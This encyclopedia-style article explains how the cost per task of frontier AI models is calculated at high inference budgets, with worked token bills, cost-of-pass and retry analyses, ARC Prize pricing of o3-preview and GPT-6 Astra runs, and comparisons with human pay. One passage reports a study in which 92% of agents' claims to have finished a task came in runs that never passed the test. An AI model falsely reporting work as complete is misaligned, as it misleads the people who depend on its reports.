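# What frontier AI models cost per task when run at high inference budgets

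## How a cost per task is calculated

An AI model's cost per task is the money it takes to run the trained model on one piece of work, such as a puzzle, a software repair or a mathematical proof. It excludes training, which the developer has already paid for. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, often do better on hard tasks when users pay for more computing to run them. A high inference budget is a large amount of such computing. With cost figures for these runs, readers can see how much capability a given sum buys and whether AI work is cheaper than the human work it might replace.

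Published costs range from a small fraction of a cent to several hundred dollars per task. Much of that variation comes from differences between the tasks, and a good part comes from which tokens were counted, what price was used, and whether the total includes failures.

### Tokens and list prices

Companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page for its Claude models, one token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. At that rate, an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper is about 125,000.

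Input tokens are everything the model reads, including instructions, documents and the results of earlier steps. Output tokens are what the model writes, and at Anthropic they cost five times as much as input. Cached input is text that the provider processed in an earlier call and can reuse, usually at a tenth of the normal input price and for less on some newer models. Many models also write reasoning tokens, which are working notes, before they answer. OpenAI hides these from the user but bills them as output, and a single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. If a run reaches its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the user pays but gets no answer.

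The list price is the public price per million tokens, before discounts. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card in force from 31 August 2026, lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. Customers who can wait for their results pay half, those who want the computing done inside the United States pay 10% more, and large customers negotiate their own terms. The provider's own computing costs can't be determined from the list price.

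### Ways to spend more on one task

A harness is the software that passes a task to the model, runs the model's tools and controls what information the model retains. Most of the choices that determine the cost of a task are settings of the model or the harness.

One choice is to let the model reason for longer, which developers let users control through a "reasoning effort" setting. OpenAI's settings range from "none" through "low" and "high" to "max", though not every model accepts every value. Higher effort produces more reasoning tokens, which increases the output bill for the same question.

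Another way to use a high inference budget is to run the same task many times in parallel and keep one result, either the answer most samples agree on or one that passes a test. The cost grows with the number of samples, and the gain depends on a good way to choose among them.

Long agent runs cost the most. An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop, carrying out each command the model issues and returning the result, until the work is finished or the budget runs out. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run on their five main benchmarks, ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. Their harness replaced the older part of the record with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, and it let the model submit up to 999 answers. Researchers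 often measure the length of such tasks by how long they take a human. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which it succeeds half the time.

Agent runs are expensive mainly because the model must reread the history of the run on every call. If that history grows steadily, total input grows with the square of the number of steps. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that agentic coding uses about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning task, and that input drives the cost. Spending also rises over the course of a run. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models three hours for each of 77 command-line tasks, and found that the first, second and third hours accounted for 18%, 31% and 51% of all spending. Rereading a steadily growing history would alone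 give a similar split of 11%, 33% and 56%.

### The bill for one run

The general formula is a sum over the types of token, plus whatever else the run used:

cost of a run = Σ (number of tokens of each type × price of that type) + tool fees + experimental computing

Tool fees are usually small. Anthropic, for example, charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and $0.08 an hour to run an agent on Anthropic's servers. Computing for experiments can cost more. An agent that trains a small model to test an idea needs processors, and the token count doesn't include that expense.

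This example uses invented token counts and the Opus 5 rates given above. An agent processes 2 million new input tokens and 18 million cached input tokens, and generates 0.4 million output tokens, including reasoning.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost | Cost without the cache discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2 million | $5.00 | $10 | $10 |
| Cached input | 18 million | $0.50 | $9 | $90 |
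| Output | 0.4 million | $25.00 | $10 | $10 |
| Total | | | $29 | $110 |

A run like this might consist of 200 calls, each with 100,000 input tokens, of which 10,000 are new. The caching discount cuts the bill by almost three quarters. Caching saves much less on a short exchange. In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.705. Caching 40,000 of the input tokens lowers that only to $0.525, because output makes up more than half of the bill.

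The $29 would rise to $31.50 if the harness cached all the new input, because Anthropic charges $6.25 per million tokens for writing text into the cache. The discount for cached input also differs between models. Claude Fable 5.1 has list prices of $10 for input and $50 for output, twice those of Opus 5, but its cached input costs only $0.25. The same token counts cost $44.50 on Fable 5.1, about 50% more than on Opus 5. Without the discount, they would cost $220, almost five times as much.

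Researchers calculate cost per task in different ways. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) computes an "actual cost" from the recorded uncached input, cached input and output tokens at published prices, and also reports the cost without caching discounts. A third calculation uses the same price per token for every model, which, according to the paper, is how most earlier work reports savings. Li and colleagues apply no caching discount, so their dollar figures are upper bounds and may be several times what a customer would have paid. When the method behind a cost figure for a long agent run is unknown, the figure could be off by a similar factor.

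### Attempts, tasks and solved tasks

An attempt is one run of a model at one task, successful or not. Its cost varies even between identical runs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two identical runs differed 30-fold in tokens, but its own reruns of identical instructions varied only 1.34-fold. The 30-fold difference comes from an extreme pair of runs, while 1.34-fold is closer to an ordinary spread. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* also reports that the variation is larger on the problems that use the most tokens. A cost per attempt is therefore an average, and the cost of a single long run is weak evidence of what the next one would cost.

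The cost per task attempted is the total cost of all attempts at a task. The cost per task solved is the total cost of the run, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of ten tasks, at $29 an attempt, and solves six. The cost per attempt is $29, the cost per task attempted is $116, and the cost per task solved is $193. All three figures are correct, and a headline might call any of them the cost "per task".

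In the runs by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per task attempted and $838 per task solved. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, the cheapest model in the comparison, cost $3.71 per task attempted and $19 per task solved. Between 83% and 99% of each model's cost came from tasks it never solved. Astra's successful runs cost $101 on average, but that figure understates the cost of a success, because nobody could have known in advance which tasks it would solve.

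Failed runs also tend to be expensive. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), they cost 1.27 times as much as successful runs and lasted about four times as long. The weakest model in that study had the lowest price per token but needed the most calls and the most time per task. A low price per token is a poor guide to the cost per task, and an even poorer guide to the cost per solved task.

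### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combined cost and success in one number. For a given model and problem, let C be the expected cost of one attempt and R the probability that an attempt gives a correct answer. If attempts are independent, the chance that the first success comes at attempt k is (1 − R)^(k−1) × R, and the average number of attempts needed is 1/R. The expected cost of one correct answer, the cost-of-pass, is then

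v = C / R

If the $29 run succeeds 40% of the time, one success takes 2.5 attempts on average, so the cost-of-pass is $72.50. If a model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

The result is an average and does not account for risk, as Erol and colleagues acknowledge. At a 40% success rate, five attempts still have about an 8% chance of all failing, which would leave the user with a $145 bill and no answer.

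C can include more than the cost of tokens. Erol and colleagues list tool fees, the cost of checking each attempt and the losses that wrong answers cause, though their own results count only tokens. If a person must check every attempt for $30, the cost per attempt rises to $59 and the cost per correct answer to $147.50, more than half of which is the checker's pay. Many published figures are for tasks that a program can mark at almost no cost, so they do not apply to work that a person has to check.

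A higher budget lowers the cost-of-pass, v, only if it raises the success rate by a larger factor than the cost. Three samples cost three times as much as one, so they must more than triple the chance of success, which is impossible when the model already succeeds 40% of the time. Erol and colleagues tried majority voting over three and four samples with six lightweight and large models from 2024 and found no saving on any of their six test sets. Higher budgets can lower v when success is rare. For example, a run that costs five times as much and raises the success rate from 1% to 10% halves the cost-of-pass. A user who needs one particular answer may also pay for reliability even when v rises.

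### When the formula fails

C/R assumes that a failed attempt leaves the odds of the next one unchanged. This is false for a set of tasks of mixed difficulty, even if every attempt starts afresh, because a failure is evidence that the task is hard. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives a simple example in which half the tasks have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, so the average is 50%. At $29 an attempt, dividing average cost by average success gives $58 per solved task, which is right for one attempt at each. But nine tenths of the tasks that fail are hard, so retrying every failed task once raises the share solved only from 50% to 59%, and the cost per solved task rises to about $74. Continuing until every task is solved would cost $161 per task.

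Huang then measured the effect on recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as its model. Each of 500 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified had four recorded runs. For each task, Huang averaged over every possible order of the four runs, stopping each sequence at the first success.

| Attempts allowed | Spending per task | Tasks solved | Average cost per solved task | Cost per additional solved task |
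|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.42 | 59.7% | $0.70 | |
| 2 | $0.61 | 66.1% | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | $0.77 | 68.5% | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | $0.93 | 70.0% | $1.32 | $10.14 |

Using the averages from one attempt, the formula would have given $0.70 in every row. But the average cost nearly doubles, and the additional tasks solved on the fourth attempt cost over fourteen times as much as those solved on the first.

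One fix is to calculate C/R for each task separately and then average the results, as Erol and colleagues do, but this requires many attempts per task. With the eight attempts they made, a task whose true success rate is 5% has a two-in-three chance of showing no successes, which makes its estimated cost infinite. Cost-of-pass is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, which are the ones that attract high budgets.

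The formula fails when nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A program that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its cost-of-pass is four times the price of a guess, which is almost zero. Four guesses contain one right answer on average, but they are useless to a buyer who cannot tell which one is right. Erol and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, guess this way on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002 per question. The figure for the best model that did not guess at random was $8.07, on a measure that uses a human expert where the expert is cheaper.

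An agent's claim that it has completed a task is not a reliable substitute for a test. Li and colleagues recorded each time an agent declared its task complete, and 92% of those declarations came in runs that never passed the test. Huang's retry costs also depend on a reliable test after every attempt, because without one nobody knows when to stop retrying.

### The score curve

Each of these figures describes a single budget or number of attempts. A score curve shows how a model's or person's score changes with the money spent. The score may be the share of tasks solved, the chance of solving a single task, or some measure of quality. The second and third columns of the table above give four points on such a curve.

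A curve of score against spending per task can be read at a fixed budget or at a fixed score. The OpenHands agent solves 66.1% of the tasks at $0.61 per task, and reaching 70% takes $0.93 per task. Most benchmark results are scores at a fixed budget, while most claims that AI is getting cheaper concern spending at a fixed score.

Comparing models' scores at a fixed budget gives results that depend on the budget chosen if scores are still rising at that point. The same effect appears in the results of Li and colleagues, who limited runs by time rather than money. Hunyuan hy4 ranks fourth of 15 models after three hours but would have ranked ninth after one. The spending needed to reach a fixed score has no finite value for a model that never reaches it, so this measure suits tasks that every model in the comparison can already do. Comparing an agent's curve with that of a person given the same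 budget provides further measures.

A curve of score against cost depends on the model, the harness and the rules of the test. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main benchmarks under two sets of rules, with and without telling the model whether each submission was correct, and the scores differed on some benchmarks. They argue that evaluators should publish the whole curve and state the rules. They also warn against reading too much into a flat curve, because the run may have hit a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, and more spending might still have raised the score under other rules.

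## Puzzle and game runs priced by the ARC Prize Foundation

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in April 2024 to test how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. Since December 2024 it has published the cost alongside the score for many of the frontier models it tests. Every model gets the same tasks, and the code that runs the tests is open source, so these figures are easier to compare than most. They still need care, because one famous run has had three different prices for the same tokens, and a change of harness roughly halved the cost of another set of runs.

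### The tests and the costing rules

Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's yearly competition. ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, has the same format but often combines several rules in one task. At least two members of the public solved each task without training. Only two to ten people attempted each one, however, so a typical person might well miss some.

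ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on both whether a model completes each level and how many actions it needs, compared with the median among people who completed that level. A model that finishes every game but takes far more actions than people did therefore scores well below 100%.

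Most of the results below come from "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to developers' servers to test their models. ARC-AGI-1 has 100 of these tasks, ARC-AGI-2 has 120, and ARC-AGI-3 has 55 semi-private games.

Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation calculates the cost of a run by multiplying its tokens by the provider's public retail prices. The policy has no rule for pricing cached input. How cached input is priced could change the cost of the games, as with other long agent runs, several-fold. It hardly matters for the grid puzzles, because the model receives one short question and returns one answer.

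Each result comes from a single run. On 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 90% will typically score about 3 percentage points above or below that by chance, so small differences in score mean little. Models have no web search or code tools unless the published settings include them. The policy also caps the cost of any semi-private run at $10,000, but ARC Prize has not always followed this rule.

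### Three prices for o3-preview

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test o3-preview, an early version of its o3 reasoning model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results at two levels of compute. With six samples per task, the model used 33.5 million tokens on the 100 semi-private tasks. With 1,024 samples per task, it used 5.7 billion tokens (57 million per task), about 172 times as many. In a thread on the costs, Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) put this at 43 million words per task, about the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

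ARC Prize knew how many tokens o3-preview had used but had no price per token, because OpenAI never sold the model. ARC Prize explains in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and that its users could not buy as much computing as o3-preview had used. Every dollar figure for o3-preview is therefore based on another model's price.

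| Model whose price was borrowed | Date | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| o1-pro | 24 March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| o3-pro | 10 December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The $60 was OpenAI's list price for output from o1, the model before o3, and calculating with it gives the $20 per task that ARC Prize first reported for the smaller run. ARC Prize gave no dollar figure for the larger run at the time. The circulated figure of about $3,000 came from outsiders who scaled up the cost of the smaller run.

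ARC Prize raised its cost estimate for o3-preview tenfold in March 2025 because OpenAI had begun to sell o1-pro, a weaker model, for ten times the price that ARC Prize had assumed for o3-preview. ARC Prize thought its estimate must be too low and switched to the o1-pro price until OpenAI announced a real one. Ord noted the change from $20 to $200 per puzzle for the smaller run and reasoned that the larger one had "presumably" gone from $3,000 to $30,000. The often-repeated $30,000 per puzzle is therefore Ord's inference from a provisional price. ARC Prize has since adopted the price of o3-pro, at which the 5.7 billion tokens cost $456,000, and its table now includes the larger run.

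Whichever price is correct, the calculation applies it to every token, including the input. This overstates the cost only slightly, because the puzzles are short and nearly all of the tokens are the model's own reasoning.

One row of the current table still uses the old price. ARC Prize also ran o3-preview on 400 public tasks, and the row for six samples lists a cost of $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million, which is the price of o1-pro. At $80 per million, the run would have cost $8,880, or $22 per task instead of the $167 in the table. The mistake is visible even without knowing the token prices, because the public tasks appear to cost six times as much as the semi-private ones despite using fewer tokens each (about 280,000 against 335,000).

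The row for 1,024 samples on the public tasks also has an odd token count. It lists 9.5 billion tokens, which is 86 times as many as the smaller run on the same tasks, for 171 times as many samples. Either the samples were half as long or the count is wrong, and ARC Prize does not say which, so the row's figure of $1,900 per task is less certain.

Whether o3-preview's smaller run qualified for the ARC Prize leaderboard also depended on which model's price was used. ARC Prize accepted the run's 75.7% score because it cost less than $10,000. The run cost $2,010 at the o1 price. It would have cost $20,100 at the o1-pro price, which is over the limit, and it costs $2,680 at the o3-pro price.

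On the first chart, o3-preview seemed to do far better for its cost than the o1 models. On the chart using the March price, it was barely above their trend, which made Ord less impressed by the step from o1 to o3. That argument is much weaker at $80 per million, which is only a third more than the original $60. Ord also had a reservation unrelated to price, because OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training tasks for ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI has not published a test of how much that helped.

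### What 172 times the computing bought

On the semi-private tasks, the larger run raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, cutting the share of unsolved tasks by about half. On the public tasks, the score rose from 82.8% to 91.5%. The larger run used 172 times as much computing, a little more than seven doublings, so each doubling added an average of about 1.6 points on the semi-private set. Time per task grew much less than cost, from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, presumably because many samples ran at the same time.

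At the o3-pro price, the smaller run cost about $35 per solved task. The larger run cost $453,000 more and solved about 12 more tasks, so each additional solved task cost roughly $38,000, about 1,100 times the smaller run's average. This ratio is the same at all three prices because the price per token cancels out. A wrong price therefore distorts comparisons with another model or a person, but not necessarily comparisons between two runs of the same model.

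The curve has only two points, so nobody can tell where between them the score rose. The model might have reached 85% with 50 samples and gained almost nothing from the other 974. If so, a sensible user would have stopped early, and the $38,000 would reflect a badly chosen budget more than the model itself.

ARC Prize had also paid people roughly $5 per task to solve these puzzles. The smaller run cost 4, 40 or 5 times as much as a person, depending on which of the three prices is used, and the larger run cost about 700, 7,000 or 900 times as much. A person was cheaper in December 2024 at all three prices, but the estimates of the gap differed by up to a factor of ten.

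In April 2025, ARC Prize found that the publicly released version of o3 did worse, scoring 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks before the connection failed or timed out. It got 82% of those right, but this is not reliable evidence of a large gain from more reasoning, because the answers that came back soonest were also the most accurate, and the unanswered tasks tended to be ones that weaker models also failed. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard.

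The same thing happened in 2026, when timeouts kept Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from completing ARC-AGI-2 at maximum effort. The most expensive settings are the most likely to time out, so ARC Prize's score curves often stop short of the budgets where extra spending would be most informative.

### Falling costs on the grid puzzles

In December 2025, a year after the o3-preview runs, ARC Prize measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 per task. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.5% on ARC-AGI-1 half a year later for $0.91 per task.

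| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | 91.5% | $0.91 |
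| ARC-AGI-1 | mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, max effort | 92.5% | $2.33 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Poetiq | 54% | $30 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 |

How far the cost per task on ARC-AGI-1 fell depends heavily on how the starting point is priced. The cost fell by a factor of about 390 from the larger o3-preview run to GPT-5.2 Pro if the o3-preview run is priced at o3-pro rates. The factor would be about 290 at o1 rates and about 2,900 at o1-pro rates.

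A bigger problem is that the larger run was never an economical way to solve these puzzles. A year and a half later, Opus 4.8 at low effort reached almost the same score at a cost 6,800 times lower. Compared with the smaller run, its cost was 40 times lower and its score was 12 points higher. The factor of 6,800 mostly reflects the waste of taking 1,024 samples of everything. The factor of 40 is the better guide to progress between products someone might have used, although it understates the gain because it leaves out the higher score.

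Part of the fall in cost comes from lower list prices, and another part may come from models' familiarity with the puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 has been public since 2019. ARC Prize thought that even the released o3, which OpenAI had not trained directly on the test, had probably been exposed to it indirectly. A model that has seen many such puzzles needs less reasoning to solve another one, but that saving would not carry over to a new kind of task.

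On ARC-AGI-2, models' scores rose from 3% in April 2025 to 38% in December and 72% by the middle of 2026, while the cost per task stayed between $2.20 and $2.74. The cost per solved task, which is the cost per task divided by the score, fell from about $87 to $6 and then to under $4. This comparison at a nearly fixed budget is more trustworthy than the ARC-AGI-1 comparison because none of the prices is taken from another model.

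Spending more could still buy a higher score at a given date. In December 2025 ARC Prize listed a system from the company Poetiq at 54% for $30 per task. The system has a model criticise and revise its own answers over several rounds. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. About six months later, a score of 62% cost $1.68 per task.

Opus 4.8 gained little from its higher effort settings. On ARC-AGI-2, going from low to medium effort added 9 points for an extra $0.71 per task, but going from medium to high added only 0.4 points, or half a task out of 120, for another $0.35 per task. On ARC-AGI-1, maximum effort cost more than twice as much as high effort and also gained half a task. A single run is not enough to distinguish gains that small from chance.

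The cheapest entries come from ARC Prize's yearly competition on the website Kaggle, which tightly limits computing. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.20 per task. This cost is not strictly comparable with the others, because competition entries run on the competition's hardware instead of buying tokens at a developer's list price, and they face a separate set of private tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

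By November 2026 the frontier models were close to the maximum score on both tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 93.8% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but gives no costs. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives no figure either, and reports only that the model's 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July cost slightly more than its rivals' scores. The cost of the last 20 points is therefore unclear, although a high budget would matter most in that part of the curve.

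### GPT-6 Astra on the games

Running Opus 4.8 on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 cost about $10,000, and the model scored 1.5%. The cost per game was around $180, a hundred times the cost of running the same model on a grid puzzle at low effort.

The results changed in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score and total cost at six levels of reasoning effort, with two harnesses at each level.

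| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

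The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it gives the model back its hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

Without the hidden reasoning, the model has to rebuild its understanding of the game from its notes on every move, which uses more tokens and makes mistakes more likely. Across all twelve runs, the Provider Adapter cut the total cost from about $240,000 to $118,000. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time with the Provider Adapter. Those were presumably the easier games, so they are a poor guide to the savings on games it failed to solve with the Standard harness.

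The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The article also criticises a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two scores came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

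OpenAI had pressed for the change. In July 2026, its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI stood to benefit from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet partly accepted the argument. He considered general settings fair if every customer can use them, but still ruled out software built to beat the test. He conceded that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

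The Provider Adapter figures are probably more useful for estimating cost, because a customer who pays for Astra can switch on the same features and has good reason to. The Standard figures are better for ranking models under equal conditions, but they include considerable spending that a competent user would avoid.

### Why more reasoning made the runs cheaper

Running a model at higher effort usually costs more. On ARC-AGI-1, Opus 4.8 cost 3.5 times as much at maximum effort as at low effort. For Astra on the games, however, higher effort mostly cost less. In the Provider Adapter, the cost fell with each step up in effort, for a total drop of 26% from none to max. In the Standard harness, the cost fell by 46% between medium and max while the score rose by 24 points.

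ARC Prize does not explain this. The most likely reason is that a game takes many moves, and each one adds the cost of rereading the model's notes and history. A grid puzzle needs a single answer, so extra reasoning can only raise the cost. In a game, a model that reasons more may find the rules sooner and finish in fewer moves. With invented figures, 900 moves with little reasoning at $0.40 each cost $360, while 300 moves with more reasoning at $0.60 each cost $180. A model that never works out the rules costs the most, because it keeps playing until something stops it.

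ARC Prize's observations of Astra's play fit this account. Once the model had worked out how to play a game, it carried out its plan about as efficiently as a person or better. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. A direct test would compare the number of actions at each effort setting, but the published summary gives that number only for maximum effort.

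Astra's low-effort run on the Standard harness also does not fit the overall pattern. It cost less than the medium-effort run and scored 17.5%, half of Astra's score with no reasoning effort. A little reasoning may have led Astra to settle on wrong theories early. The result may also be chance, since each row is one run of 55 games and a few very long games could change the total cost by thousands of dollars. Noise of that kind would not erase the overall pattern, but it could change the order of neighbouring rows and of the Provider Adapter scores, which all lie within about 3 points of each other.

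### The $10,000 cap and the newest models

All twelve of these runs exceeded the $10,000 cap. They cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, and about $358,500 in total at list prices. ARC Prize cites the Astra results in its testing policy as an example of its method, so it must have revised the policy after those runs. Yet the policy still states that no semi-private run can exceed $10,000. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also say that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

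Opus 4.8 had already gone over the limit in mid-2026, and ARC Prize then announced that it would introduce a hard maximum per game. Such a maximum would affect the results by cutting off models that were slow but on the way to a solution. Neither the policy nor the Astra report explains why Astra was an exception. AI companies may donate computing credits to ARC Prize, which could make an expensive run affordable, but the policy does not describe this as a way around the cap.

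The meaning of the cap has also changed. In April 2025 Ord described it as $10,000 per task, which would explain why the smaller o3-preview run stayed on the chart even though its total cost had risen to $20,100. The current policy applies the cap to the whole run. A place on the leaderboard therefore does not prove that a run cost less than $10,000.

The newest models score even higher, but ARC Prize's results list gives no costs for them. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to Faisal. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score under the Standard harness, 81.2%. The results list gives it 97.7%, presumably with Anthropic's own features switched on. The list shows one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, and for older models such as GPT-5.6 that is the Standard score, so the column mixes scores from the two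 harnesses.

GPT-6.2 Astra's prices allow a rough estimate of what its runs would cost. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists it at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. The price of cached input fell by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40. If the new model used exactly as many tokens as the old one, it would cost 40% to 80% as much, depending on how much of the input was cached. The $18,817 run would then cost between $7,500 and $15,100, or $140 to $270 per game, which may or may not fit under the cap. The best Standard run would cost at least $10,400 and still exceed the cap. Token use probably differed between the models, so these are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

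The cap may already be realistic again with smaller models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.4% on the games in late September 2026, and its input and output prices are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. If it used as many tokens as Astra, the whole set cost about $3,800, or $70 per game. Weaker models often need more tokens for the same work, though, so the actual cost could be well above that.

### Payments to human players

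ARC Prize reports paying people about $5 per task on ARC-AGI-1 and $17 per task for its human panel on ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-3, it paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games per session, which comes to $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses.

By these figures, AI has become much cheaper than people on the grid puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice the human cost of $5, but Opus 4.8 at low effort cost about an eighth of it. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 4.8 at low effort cost a tenth of the human cost of $17, though it solved only 62% of the tasks, while the human panel collectively solved all of them.

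In September 2026, paying people to play the games was still far cheaper than running Astra. Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost an average of about $475 per game across the 55 games, and its best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $342. These are 37 and 27 times what a participant received per attempt. Participants earned about $77 an hour and spent about ten minutes on each game.

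The gap is smaller per completed game, because people often failed. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the measure ARC Prize applies to models, but that measure combines completion with efficiency, so it does not give the share of games completed. If participants completed half of their nine games, each completed game cost about $31 including the bonus, and GPT-6 Astra's $342 was 11 times as much. If they completed a quarter, each cost $56, and Astra's cost was 6 times as much. Astra clearly cost more than people did, but how much more depends on their completion rate, which the pay figures do not include.

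ARC Prize also compares energy costs, reasoning that most of the fee pays for a person's time and willingness to take part. A brain running on 20 watts for 90 minutes uses 0.6 cents' worth of electricity, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. By this measure, people would be half a million times cheaper than Astra. The comparison is lopsided because Astra's list price covers processors, staff and profit as well as electricity, while the figure for people leaves out the fee that anyone who wants a game played would have to pay.

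The fees are a weak measure of what the work is worth. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public for the games, did not select them for skill at puzzles, and paid them enough to turn up. No employer pays for solved grids or finished games, so there is no market price to check the fees against. For tasks that need a software engineer or a research scientist, human labor would cost far more per hour and take far longer than ten minutes, so a ratio of 27 on a short game does not reliably indicate the ratio for those tasks.

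## Bills for agent runs in software and research benchmarks

In software and research benchmarks, an agent gets a task, such as repairing a program or deriving a physical quantity, and can use tools for minutes or days. Published costs range from under a dollar to $2,600 for a single run. These figures come from many evaluators, who set different limits and count failures differently, whereas ARC Prize applies one costing policy to every model.

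### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that comparing agents by accuracy alone is misleading, because an agent can raise its accuracy just by calling its model more often. They ran each agent five times on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and reported the average total cost alongside the average accuracy. Costs varied widely, mainly because of LATS, an agent that explores many candidate programs before choosing one.

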